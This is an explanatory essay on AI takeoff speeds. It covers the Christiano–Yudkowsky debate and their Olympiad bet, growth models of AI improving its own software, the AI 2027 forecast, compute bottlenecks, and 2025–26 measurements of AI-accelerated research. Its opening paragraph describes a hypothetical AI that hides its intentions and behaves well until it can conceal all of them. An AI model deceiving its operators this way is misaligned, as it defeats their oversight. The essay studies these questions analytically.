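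Yudkowsky described another way steady progress could look sudden. An AI that can hide only 95% of its intentions from its operators has good reason to behave well and wait to act until it can hide all of them. Its skill at concealment may improve smoothly, but the operators see only good behaviour until it acts.

Christiano granted that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't, and then one day became willing. The accumulated improvement would then arrive all at once.

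*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) combines parts of both views. It assumes that AI ability will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, but that there is a significant chance of a large jump in ability over a short period once AI can do expert-level machine learning research. Suppose ability rises by one step whenever research effort doubles. If effort doubles every year while people do the research and every week once AI does it, ability goes from rising one step a year to fifty-two, even though each doubling of effort still adds only one step.

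### What each man expected to see beforehand

The two struggled to find something to bet on. The table below shows roughly how their expectations differed in 2021. Codex was then a new OpenAI model for writing computer code.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output | very likely grows 10% in some year before any catastrophe | probably stays near its trend, though 10% is possible |
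| Income from AI coding tools such as Codex | starts below $10 million a year, then roughly doubles every year | could stagnate for five years or leap within two |
| Investment in AI | reaches trillions of dollars, spread over every promising approach | may miss the approach that matters |
| The decisive system | an improved version of products already in wide use | possibly an odd prototype that few people had funded |

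Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted crazy things at the end and nothing unusual beforehand, so he couldn't tell what would count against it. He thought that people who claim events have proved them right should have said in advance what they expected. Yudkowsky replied that he was more confident about what happens after AI has risen well above the human level, and that the period before that was harder to predict.

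This makes the theories hard to test. A year of 10% growth caused by AI would be good evidence for Christiano's view, but a year of 3% growth would fit Yudkowsky's view and also Christiano's, if the takeoff hadn't started.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how people would react. Christiano expected that everyone would probably already be alarmed by the time very powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, which spread in fairly predictable waves that everybody could see. He said regulators had still kept to their leisurely pace, and nobody scrambled to build more factories once the rich countries had most of their vaccines. People may therefore fail to act on the warning that gradual change gives them.

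### How often technologies jump

People can check Christiano's claim about the record of technology. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts searched history for discontinuities and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. If the longest bridge had been getting 2 metres longer each year and a new one beat the record by 300 metres, that would be a jump of about 150 years.

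*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends. It identifies ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, which it calls large, robust discontinuities. The first nuclear weapons, for example, released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. Another five events produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The study's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), counts 53 events with smaller or less robust jumps.

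The rate of ten events in 37 trends probably overstates how common large jumps are, because AI Impacts began with technologies that people had suggested for seeming discontinuous. That is according to *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a forum post that tries to estimate how common such jumps are. In the post's own sample of 50 technologies, 12 have a big discontinuity. Its writer guessed that about a third of these would still count after a closer look, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, and thought that even this might be too high. So large jumps are uncommon, but not so rare that anyone can rule one out for AI.

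Measuring jumps in years of progress also sets a much higher threshold for fast-moving fields than for slow ones. If a record rises by 0.1% a year, a hundred-year jump raises it by only about a tenth. If some AI ability doubles every year, a jump of that length multiplies it by about 10³⁰, and even a ten-year jump multiplies it by about a thousand. An AI that gained two years of progress in one night could upset a government's plans, but the jump would be far too small for AI Impacts' list.

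Whether progress looks smooth also depends on who is watching. European and American shipbuilders improved steamships over decades, but the warships that arrived in 1853 shocked most people in Japan. The study measures how often a technology departs from its own trend, but people outside the field may know nothing about that trend.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one forecast on which they differed. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two days, and roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold. Christiano recorded the resulting bet in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

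Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest in any year from 2022 to 2025 and work within the contest's time limits. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. He defined the hardest problem as number 6, but number 3 would count instead if number 6 was geometry, or if number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics.

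Yudkowsky and Christiano had borrowed most of the bet's conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a competition that required developers to publish their AI's code before the contest. Yudkowsky called that requirement a foolish obstacle and said his figure was for the technical capability. The two also had different deadlines in mind, as Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025 and Christiano meant the Olympiad itself. In a clarification on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a public prediction market about the bet, Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet on whether "An AI built before the IMO is able to get a gold".

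In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. They solved problem 6, which nearly all the students failed to solve. But by Christiano's rule, the hardest problem that year was problem 3, a combinatorics problem that the systems did not solve.

In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported 35 points, the minimum score for gold. OpenAI used a general language model under the human time limits, without outside tools. Former medallists graded its answers, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's. Each system solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule.

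Yudkowsky won on the terms that mattered to the two men, although nobody had met the Grand Challenge's stricter condition because neither company had published its system. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the market would pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A reader commented on Christiano's post that the market paid out and that Christiano confirmed the result. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem also held up, though Yudkowsky hadn't bet against it.

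### What the gold medals say about takeoff

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Both would rise by less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

Yudkowsky gave no such list. In the comments he stressed that he had first named several events he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and $10 trillion spent on training one AI model. Those would be better tests of their views, but Christiano didn't expect anyone to spend that much on one model until after people had faced the danger from AI.

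Christiano called the gold medal one bit of evidence. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If there had been no gold medal, the same person should have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. Starting from even odds, Yudkowsky would need seven independent wins like this one for his view to become more than 99% likely.

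Even one bit of evidence, a factor of 2, may be too large an update. A reader objected that neither man had spent long on the question, and suggested a factor of 1.05 instead. Christiano agreed that readers could reasonably change their minds very little, and described his forecast as mostly an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Both men had also thought a gold medal unlikely. Another reader had guessed 30%, so the result favors that reader over Yudkowsky nearly as much as it favors Yudkowsky over Christiano.

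The bet was also the wrong test for a dispute about takeoff, since it measured when AI would reach a certain level, not how smoothly it got there. AI passed through intermediate stages on the way to gold. By April 2024, according to a comment on Christiano's post, an AI had solved 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, and the near miss came that July. Someone following the field could have seen gold coming a year ahead. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but it closely resembled his prediction that weaker versions would arrive first.

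He had pointed out beforehand that few people had invested in AI for proving theorems, so he would have learned little from a jump there about crowded and profitable fields. The medals show that a well-informed forecaster can expect a particular ability to arrive later than it does, but they give little reason to expect an AI to go from unimpressive to overwhelming in a week.

### A sudden takeoff from a different kind of AI

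By 2025 language models had improved gradually over many releases, which seemed to favour Christiano. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued that year in his essay "Foom and Doom" that this smooth progress is weak evidence about takeoff, because he doesn't expect language models to become superintelligent. He expects researchers eventually to discover a learning method closer to the human brain's, which he thinks could lead to a takeoff much like Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement".

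Byrnes points out that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas humanity invented language, farming and physics with nobody to copy. He infers that the brain uses a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning that nobody has yet reproduced. He expects that a new method of this kind will do less than existing language models while it is still missing some piece, and that most people will ignore it. He thinks that once it works well enough to impress anyone, very little further research will be needed to reach superintelligence. He guesses this would take at most about 30 person-years, which a team of sixty could finish in six months. He also expects the method to need far less computing power than language models do.

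This responds to Christiano's first premise as well as his second. Somebody does build the worse version earlier, but it looks like a failed experiment next to the products already on sale, so it attracts little money and changes nothing. Yudkowsky had imagined such a prototype in 2021, and Byrnes gave a reason it might exist.

Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years is the hardest part to accept. Modern learning methods have usually worked poorly at first and improved through years of tuning by many people. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and it took an enormous amount of engineering before these models could write a reliable program. A brain-like method would probably have its own faults to fix, and each partial fix would produce a partly useful system that people could see and sell. Byrnes can reply that much of the engineering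 since 2017 went into chips and software that the new method could reuse, and that a method that learns as efficiently as a person would need less tuning. But nobody has built such a method, so his estimate depends on how simple the brain's method turns out to be.

Language models may also find the new method before people do, though Byrnes thought a human discovery remained quite possible. If AIs find it first, the takeoff would start in a world where they already did much of the research, which is closer to the one Christiano described. If a small team finds it first, using modest computing power, outsiders would see no unusual data centre and have no earlier product to compare the method with.

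## Models of AI improving its own software, 2023 to 2026

When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in 2021, neither had a worked-out model of how fast AI research would go as AI did more of it. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built one in 2023. His report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company doubles its computing power and also finds a method that needs half as much computing power for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

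Davidson divided cognitive work into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to automate all of them than to automate a fifth of them. He measured takeoff as the time needed to get from a fifth to all. During that time, AI does more and more of the research on chips and software, so effective compute grows faster. People still slow the research as long as some tasks need them. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes ten times faster, and at 99% it goes a hundred times faster. Much of the acceleration therefore comes near the end, even if the automated share rises steadily. Davidson gave about a 25% chance that takeoff would take less than a year, and about a 50% chance that it would take less than three years.

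With his preferred settings, the model predicted that AI would first be able to do all the tasks in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast by a small research group called AI Futures Project, reports that newer data moves his date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### A growth equation for software

Most work since then has focused on software, because a company can start using a better algorithm almost at once but has to wait for a better chip to be manufactured. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, gives the most detailed argument that one could happen.

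The basic model takes one equation from the economics of technological progress. Let A be the level of software, on a scale where doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much cognitive work, and let E be the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c sets the initial pace. λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate from a given research effort by 29%.

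While people do the research, E depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with A gives:

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if the ratio λ/β, usually called r, is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Because r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, researchers can estimate it from history. It plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's multiplier k.

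The equation also implies that each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. This is because software at every point in a doubling is twice as good as it was at the matching point in the previous one, so its growth rate is 2^(λ − β) times as high.

The table compares three settings in which the first doubling takes three months.

| | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.8, β = 0.4 |
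|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% longer | 7% shorter | 24% shorter |
| First four doublings, in months | 3, 3.2, 3.4, 3.7 | 3, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 | 3, 2.3, 1.7, 1.3 |
| Improvement after 6 months | 3.8 times | 4.2 times | 5.2 times |
| Improvement after 12 months | 12 times | 23 times | about 5,700 times |
| Time to improve a thousandfold | 42 months | 22 months | 11.6 months |
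| Total time for all doublings | unlimited | about 45 months | about 12 months |

Each total is the first doubling time, 3 months, divided by the fraction by which each later doubling time is shorter than the one before. This gives 3 / (1 − 0.933), or 44.8 months, when r is 1.2, and 3 / (1 − 0.758), or 12.4 months, when r is 2.

The three paths look alike for the first half year. With a 10% error in measuring software efficiency, an analyst could easily confuse a 3.8-fold improvement with a 4.2-fold one. When r is 2, software is about 60 times better by month 10 and thousands of times better by month 12, less than two weeks before the equation stops giving finite values.

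Takeoff can be fast even if r is below 1. With r at 0.8, software improves about twelvefold in the first year. By comparison, Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software has recently been doubling in efficiency about every six months, which is fourfold a year.

The speed also depends on more than r. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, r is again 1.2, but the doublings take about 27 months in total instead of 45. Forethought's graphs leave out duplicated work among researchers, which amounts to setting λ to 1, so their curves are steeper than the same r would give with a lower λ.

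### What stops the doublings

Software can improve only so far on a fixed stock of chips, because the chips carry out a fixed number of operations a second and any task must take some minimum number of operations. Near that limit, further research achieves nothing, so r falls to zero. Progress would start to slow earlier, as soon as r dropped below 1.

So an explosion could be brief and still enormous. If r stayed at 2 for ten doublings and then fell below 1, software would improve a thousandfold in under a year before progress began to slow. Its size would depend on how much software could still be improved once an AI could first do all the research.

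Eth and Davidson think AI software has a lot of room to improve. They argue that humans are presumably the first creatures on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest that could exist. They also expect companies to train the first fully automated researcher with far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up. If so, the brain learns much more efficiently than that AI would, and the software could improve at least enough to close that gap. The second reason is stronger because the brain is a working example of more efficient learning, though estimates of how much computation it performs differ by factors of thousands.

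### Estimating r from the history of algorithms

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson's crudest example covers algorithms of all kinds. The typical class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4.

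That calculation assumes that the number of programmers is a fair measure of the effort going into new algorithms, although most programmers never invent one. The research group Epoch made more careful estimates for particular fields, and the Forethought paper relies mainly on those.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Recognising images | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
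| Solving logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant area to modern AI, but Epoch's range for it runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are consistent with either a slowdown or an explosion. The estimate also concerns the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power each one uses after training.

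They thought that combining better training methods with other improvements, such as better instructions for a model or faster ways to run it, might raise the estimates of r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency figures miss might raise them by another factor of two. This gave a range of about 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments, while their scenario assumed a fixed supply of chips.

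These adjustments are as large as the differences the data were supposed to settle. On a logarithmic scale, the final range is centred on 1, and Eth and Davidson conclude only that an explosion seems at least fairly likely if nobody prevents it.

Eth and Davidson also had to estimate a starting speed. The computing power used to train a leading model in 2025 could then run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. But if the first automated researchers needed a thousand seconds of computing to match one second of a human expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only ten thousand people. Better software would soon reduce the computing needed, though, and they guessed that the doubling time might fall from six months to one or two.

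Suppose the first doubling takes one month. If r is 0.7, the first five doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in 300 days. If r is 3, they take about 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the infinite series of doublings would end after 81 days.

In a software explosion, the number of AI systems doing research doubles without any new data centres, so outsiders who counted data centres might see nothing unusual. Eth and Davidson point out that many proposals for regulating AI rely on keeping track of chips, or on testing systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If software improved a thousandfold, a model trained with well below that amount could be far more capable than the models the rule was written for.

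They also considered whether people would react as AI progress accelerated. In the Covid pandemic, governments imposed restrictions when cases rose and dropped them when cases fell. People might similarly slow AI research when it seemed too fast and let it speed up when it seemed too slow. This could keep growth close to a steady exponential even though no law of nature requires r to be exactly 1, but only if people noticed the acceleration in time.

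### Years of progress squeezed into one

In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden turned to how long such an explosion might last, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*. They ran many simulations with different values for three quantities:

- the speed-up when AI first takes over all the research, from 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8
- the initial value of r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2
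- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits

In the simulations, r falls as software approaches those limits, so every explosion eventually ends. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time. They defined a year of progress as what better chips, more chips and better software together produce in a year at recent rates, although only the software improves in the simulated explosion.

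The initial speed-up has a large effect on these results. If research becomes eight times faster and stays at that speed, one year produces eight years' worth of software progress without any further acceleration. The measure of progress also includes hardware, so this would equal fewer than eight years of total progress, but it could still be more than three. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 might still expect several years of progress in one, so the 60% figure is not the probability of endless acceleration.

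The estimate is also a judgement, because Davidson and Houlden chose the ranges from limited data, and other reasonable ranges would give other probabilities. But three years of AI progress in one year is a useful scenario to plan for, because an institution can ask how it would have coped if everything AI learned to do between 2023 and 2026 had arrived in a few months.

### The takeoff in *AI 2027*

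*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, made the idea of a fast takeoff familiar to many people outside the field. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. An accompanying paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), starts from a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding for AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The paper assumes that this AI arrives in March 2027 and that training compute doesn't increase afterwards.

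They first estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, and then how much AI would speed up the work at each stage.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | March 2027, assumed |
| AI that matches the best human researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
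| AI vastly better than any human researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | | April 2028 |

The middle estimates add up to 118 years of human research, which the forecast fits into 13 months. The last stage accounts for 95 of those years. That work would take about four and a half months at 250 times normal speed and 17 days at 2,000 times. The speed-up rises from 250 to 2,000 during the stage, so the forecast duration falls between four and a half months and 17 days.

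Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the superhuman coder to make coding about a hundred times faster but research only five times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to choose them and interpret the results. This allows for some of Kelly's objection, but the later speed-ups depend on AI getting very good at choosing experiments.

The forecast of "about a year" is very uncertain. Its 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, which means a takeoff of three months to more than seven decades. The estimate of 95 years has an 80% interval of 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note in December 2025 saying that the forecast depends heavily on intuition, which they consider unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

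The table is best read as a worked example of how a century of research could fit into a year if AI made research hundreds of times faster. Most of the numbers used to estimate that speedup are guesses.

### The AI Futures model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast in December 2025. Their new model separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The modeled takeoff starts with an "automated coder" that could replace a company's entire coding staff and ends with a superintelligence. At nearly every cognitive task, the superintelligence's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over ordinary professionals.

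Once AI does all the coding, more coding helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Better taste still helps, since someone who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips. In the model, improvements in taste alone could make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. This is the same comparison as the one between λ and β.

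In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the speed-up took about 70% as long as the one before. With Lifland's middle estimates in the new model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. But the estimates are uncertain, and the doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. In 17% of the simulations, they shorten at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model.

The new model also lets the supply of computing power grow, so a takeoff can continue even when taste alone isn't enough. For the time from an automated coder to superintelligence, AI Futures Project gives these probabilities:

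| Length of takeoff | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland raised the model's figures partly because it leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. He also thought that companies with abundant AI labour would shift to research that needs fewer experiments. He gave a 40% chance that the takeoff would last at least three years or never reach superintelligence, which would be much slower than the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

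The slower forecast came mostly from a new way of estimating the feedback, based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various measures. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on how long the takeoff would last than on when it would begin. He expected little evidence on takeoff speed over the following year, and thought disagreements over how to build the model mattered more than the exact values put into it.

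In the simulations, early takeoffs tend to be fast, because the same settings make AI more useful both before and after it automates coding. Kokotajlo also questioned this result. He suspected that a late takeoff might be very fast too, since companies would have far more computing power by then. A new method that had barely worked on 2027's computers could improve very quickly on the much larger ones of 2040.

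In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The earlier date gives people less time to prepare, but it doesn't mean the takeoff would be shorter. A later revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates that events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. It also changes the model to account for the training companies have to do before a software improvement takes effect. Its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for companies or governments deciding to slow down.

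### Experiments and the supply of chips

All these models have to assume how far extra researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose researchers and chips matter equally at first, and a company then gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips. If σ is 2, research goes about 30 times faster. If σ is 0.5, it goes slightly less than twice as fast, and adding even more researchers could never take it past double. If σ is 0, the extra researchers add nothing.

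Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they treated all research computing alike, σ was about 2.6, which would let AI researchers largely make up for a shortage of chips. But useful experiments may have to be about as large as the newest models. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments of that size the companies could run, σ was about −0.1, in effect zero.

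Data from the same four companies therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large experiments have to be. If experiments must match the scale of the newest models, a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of them, and progress would slow as ideas became harder to find, however many AI researchers there were. If small experiments are good enough, better software reduces the computing power each one needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

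Eth and Davidson argue that small experiments can often stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment started, stop it once the answer was clear, and concentrate on work that needs little computing, such as improving the instructions and tools around a model.

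The GPT-4 example doesn't show that researchers can tell which new methods that succeed on small models will also work on large ones, because OpenAI was predicting how a known method would perform at a larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, gives reason to doubt that they can. An earlier estimate had put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but when Gundlach's team tested the main innovations on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the improvement they could eventually explain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing power.

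If past software progress depended on ever-larger computers, estimates of r from that period are probably too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. The overestimate may be small, because an automated research company would start with very large computers and might find many improvements that work at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured progress from a period when nobody had millions of AI researchers looking for such improvements.

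### The time it takes to train a model

Even if an idea is perfect, a company may have to train a new model to use it, which can take months. When r is 2, software is about 60 times better by month 10 than at the start, and all the remaining doublings in the equation occur within the next 2.4 months. A company whose training runs lasted two months could finish only one in that time. It couldn't improve its software as fast as in the equation unless it found ways to improve its AI without retraining.

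Eth and Davidson reply that training runs could get shorter. If software becomes 30 times more efficient at training, a company can use a factor of 3 to shorten a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to improve the model. If the company did this again, the next run would take about a week. They also mention changing parts of an existing model without retraining it, and think training time would more likely delay an explosion than prevent one.

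Part of each improvement would go toward shortening training runs, so the models would improve more slowly than the simple equation suggests. Other steps also take time, including checking that a new model works and isn't dangerous. A firm racing its rivals might be tempted to skip some of those tests, so the steps that give people time to understand each new system could be among the first it cuts.

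### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

Arguments for an intelligence explosion usually assume that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that this is a very strong claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence, which leading defenders of the idea, including Bostrom, hadn't supplied.

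One of his reasons for doubt is that ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. But these figures still give an r of about 5, well above 1. Over about 43 years, chip density doubled roughly every two years, or more than 21 times, and r is that number divided by the roughly 4.2 doublings in the number of researchers. Chip research got much harder but still improved chips fast enough for an explosion, had the chips been able to do the research themselves.

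Thorstad's point about measurement is harder to answer. Intelligence may grow much more slowly than the quantities that make it possible. Computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce fairly steady gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting, so doubling the efficiency of AI software doesn't double the AI's intelligence. If each doubling adds the same number of points on some scale of ability, an explosion in software efficiency might produce only steady progress in what AI can do.

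How sharply progress accelerates depends on r. When r is 2, software doubles 2.4 times in the first six months and about ten times in the next six, so ability accelerates sharply even if each doubling counts as an equal step. When r is 1.2, software doubles 2.1 times in the first six months and 2.4 times in the next six, which an outside observer would hardly call an explosion. In the model, research can also speed up without AIs getting much cleverer, because better software lets a company run more of them, provided they can find useful things to do.

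Thorstad also stresses that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest. Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate suggests that experiments could be such a bottleneck, and nobody has yet found a way to rule this out.

Eth and Davidson's estimates of r, published after Thorstad's article, are closer to the kind of evidence he asked for than an analogy with chimpanzees or nuclear reactors. But a range of 0.5 to 2 can't justify confidence that an explosion will or won't happen. A company that had fully automated its research would learn more from its first few doublings, if it could measure them precisely enough to tell whether the second took 3.2 months or 2.8. Eth and Davidson recommend that companies measure their software progress regularly and show the results to trusted outsiders, because otherwise only the companies would have those figures.

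## How fast AI research was speeding up in 2025 and 2026

AI companies published many more measurements of this kind in 2026, and Anthropic let outsiders examine some that it had kept private. The figures often seem to disagree because some measure how capable AI systems are, some measure how much of the research AI does, and a few measure how much faster the research goes as a result.

Whether recursive self-improvement has already started depends on the definition. A note by two METR researchers (METR, 2026) lists several. Some writers count any help AI gives in improving AI. Others require progress to grow faster than exponentially, or require AI to improve AI entirely without people. By the first definition, it began years ago, and the dispute is about how strong the effect has become.

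### Task lengths and an index of capabilities

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs the AI on the same tasks. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted even then that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for that period. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* gives quite different doubling times depending on where the trend starts.

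| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 4 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

The forum post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and they can't keep increasing that share for long.

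By March 2026, AI models had begun to exceed the range that METR's tests can measure reliably. METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers anything above that unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March 2026 also cut some recent values by up to 20%. The horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up again during 2026.

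The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, so it can compare old models given easy tests with new ones given hard tests. Epoch calculates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen at a steady 14 to 16 points a year, reaching 150 with GPT-5 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

A steady rise in the index and a horizon that doubles every few months can describe the same progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the horizon grew about 61-fold, or nearly six doublings, which works out to about four points per doubling. At that rate, a rise of 15 points a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles every three to four months. This conversion rests on only two models, but it shows why a straight line on the index needn't mean that AI is improving slowly.

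The steady climb also does not require much help from AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. They cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms have the same effect as a further threefold increase in compute each year. Together these would add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than Epoch observed. The threefold estimate dates from 2024, before AI agents wrote much of the code.

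### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic also reported that each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies about researchers' speed. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before. Even if coding became instant, they could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work also got faster, or that each line of code now achieves less. One reader favoured the second explanation, saying that easier coding lets people test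 more product ideas but that they find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure covering all its AI research. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figure would be too high if Claude tends to overrate its contribution.

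If the 26% of work that Claude led took no human time and everything else stayed the same, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking its work.

Anthropic's direct estimates of the speed-up were above 1.35 but below 2. In August the company publicly described a considerable speed-up that fell short of a doubling (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In September it still found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. These estimates are consistent with its reports that Claude wrote most of its code and led about a quarter of its research.

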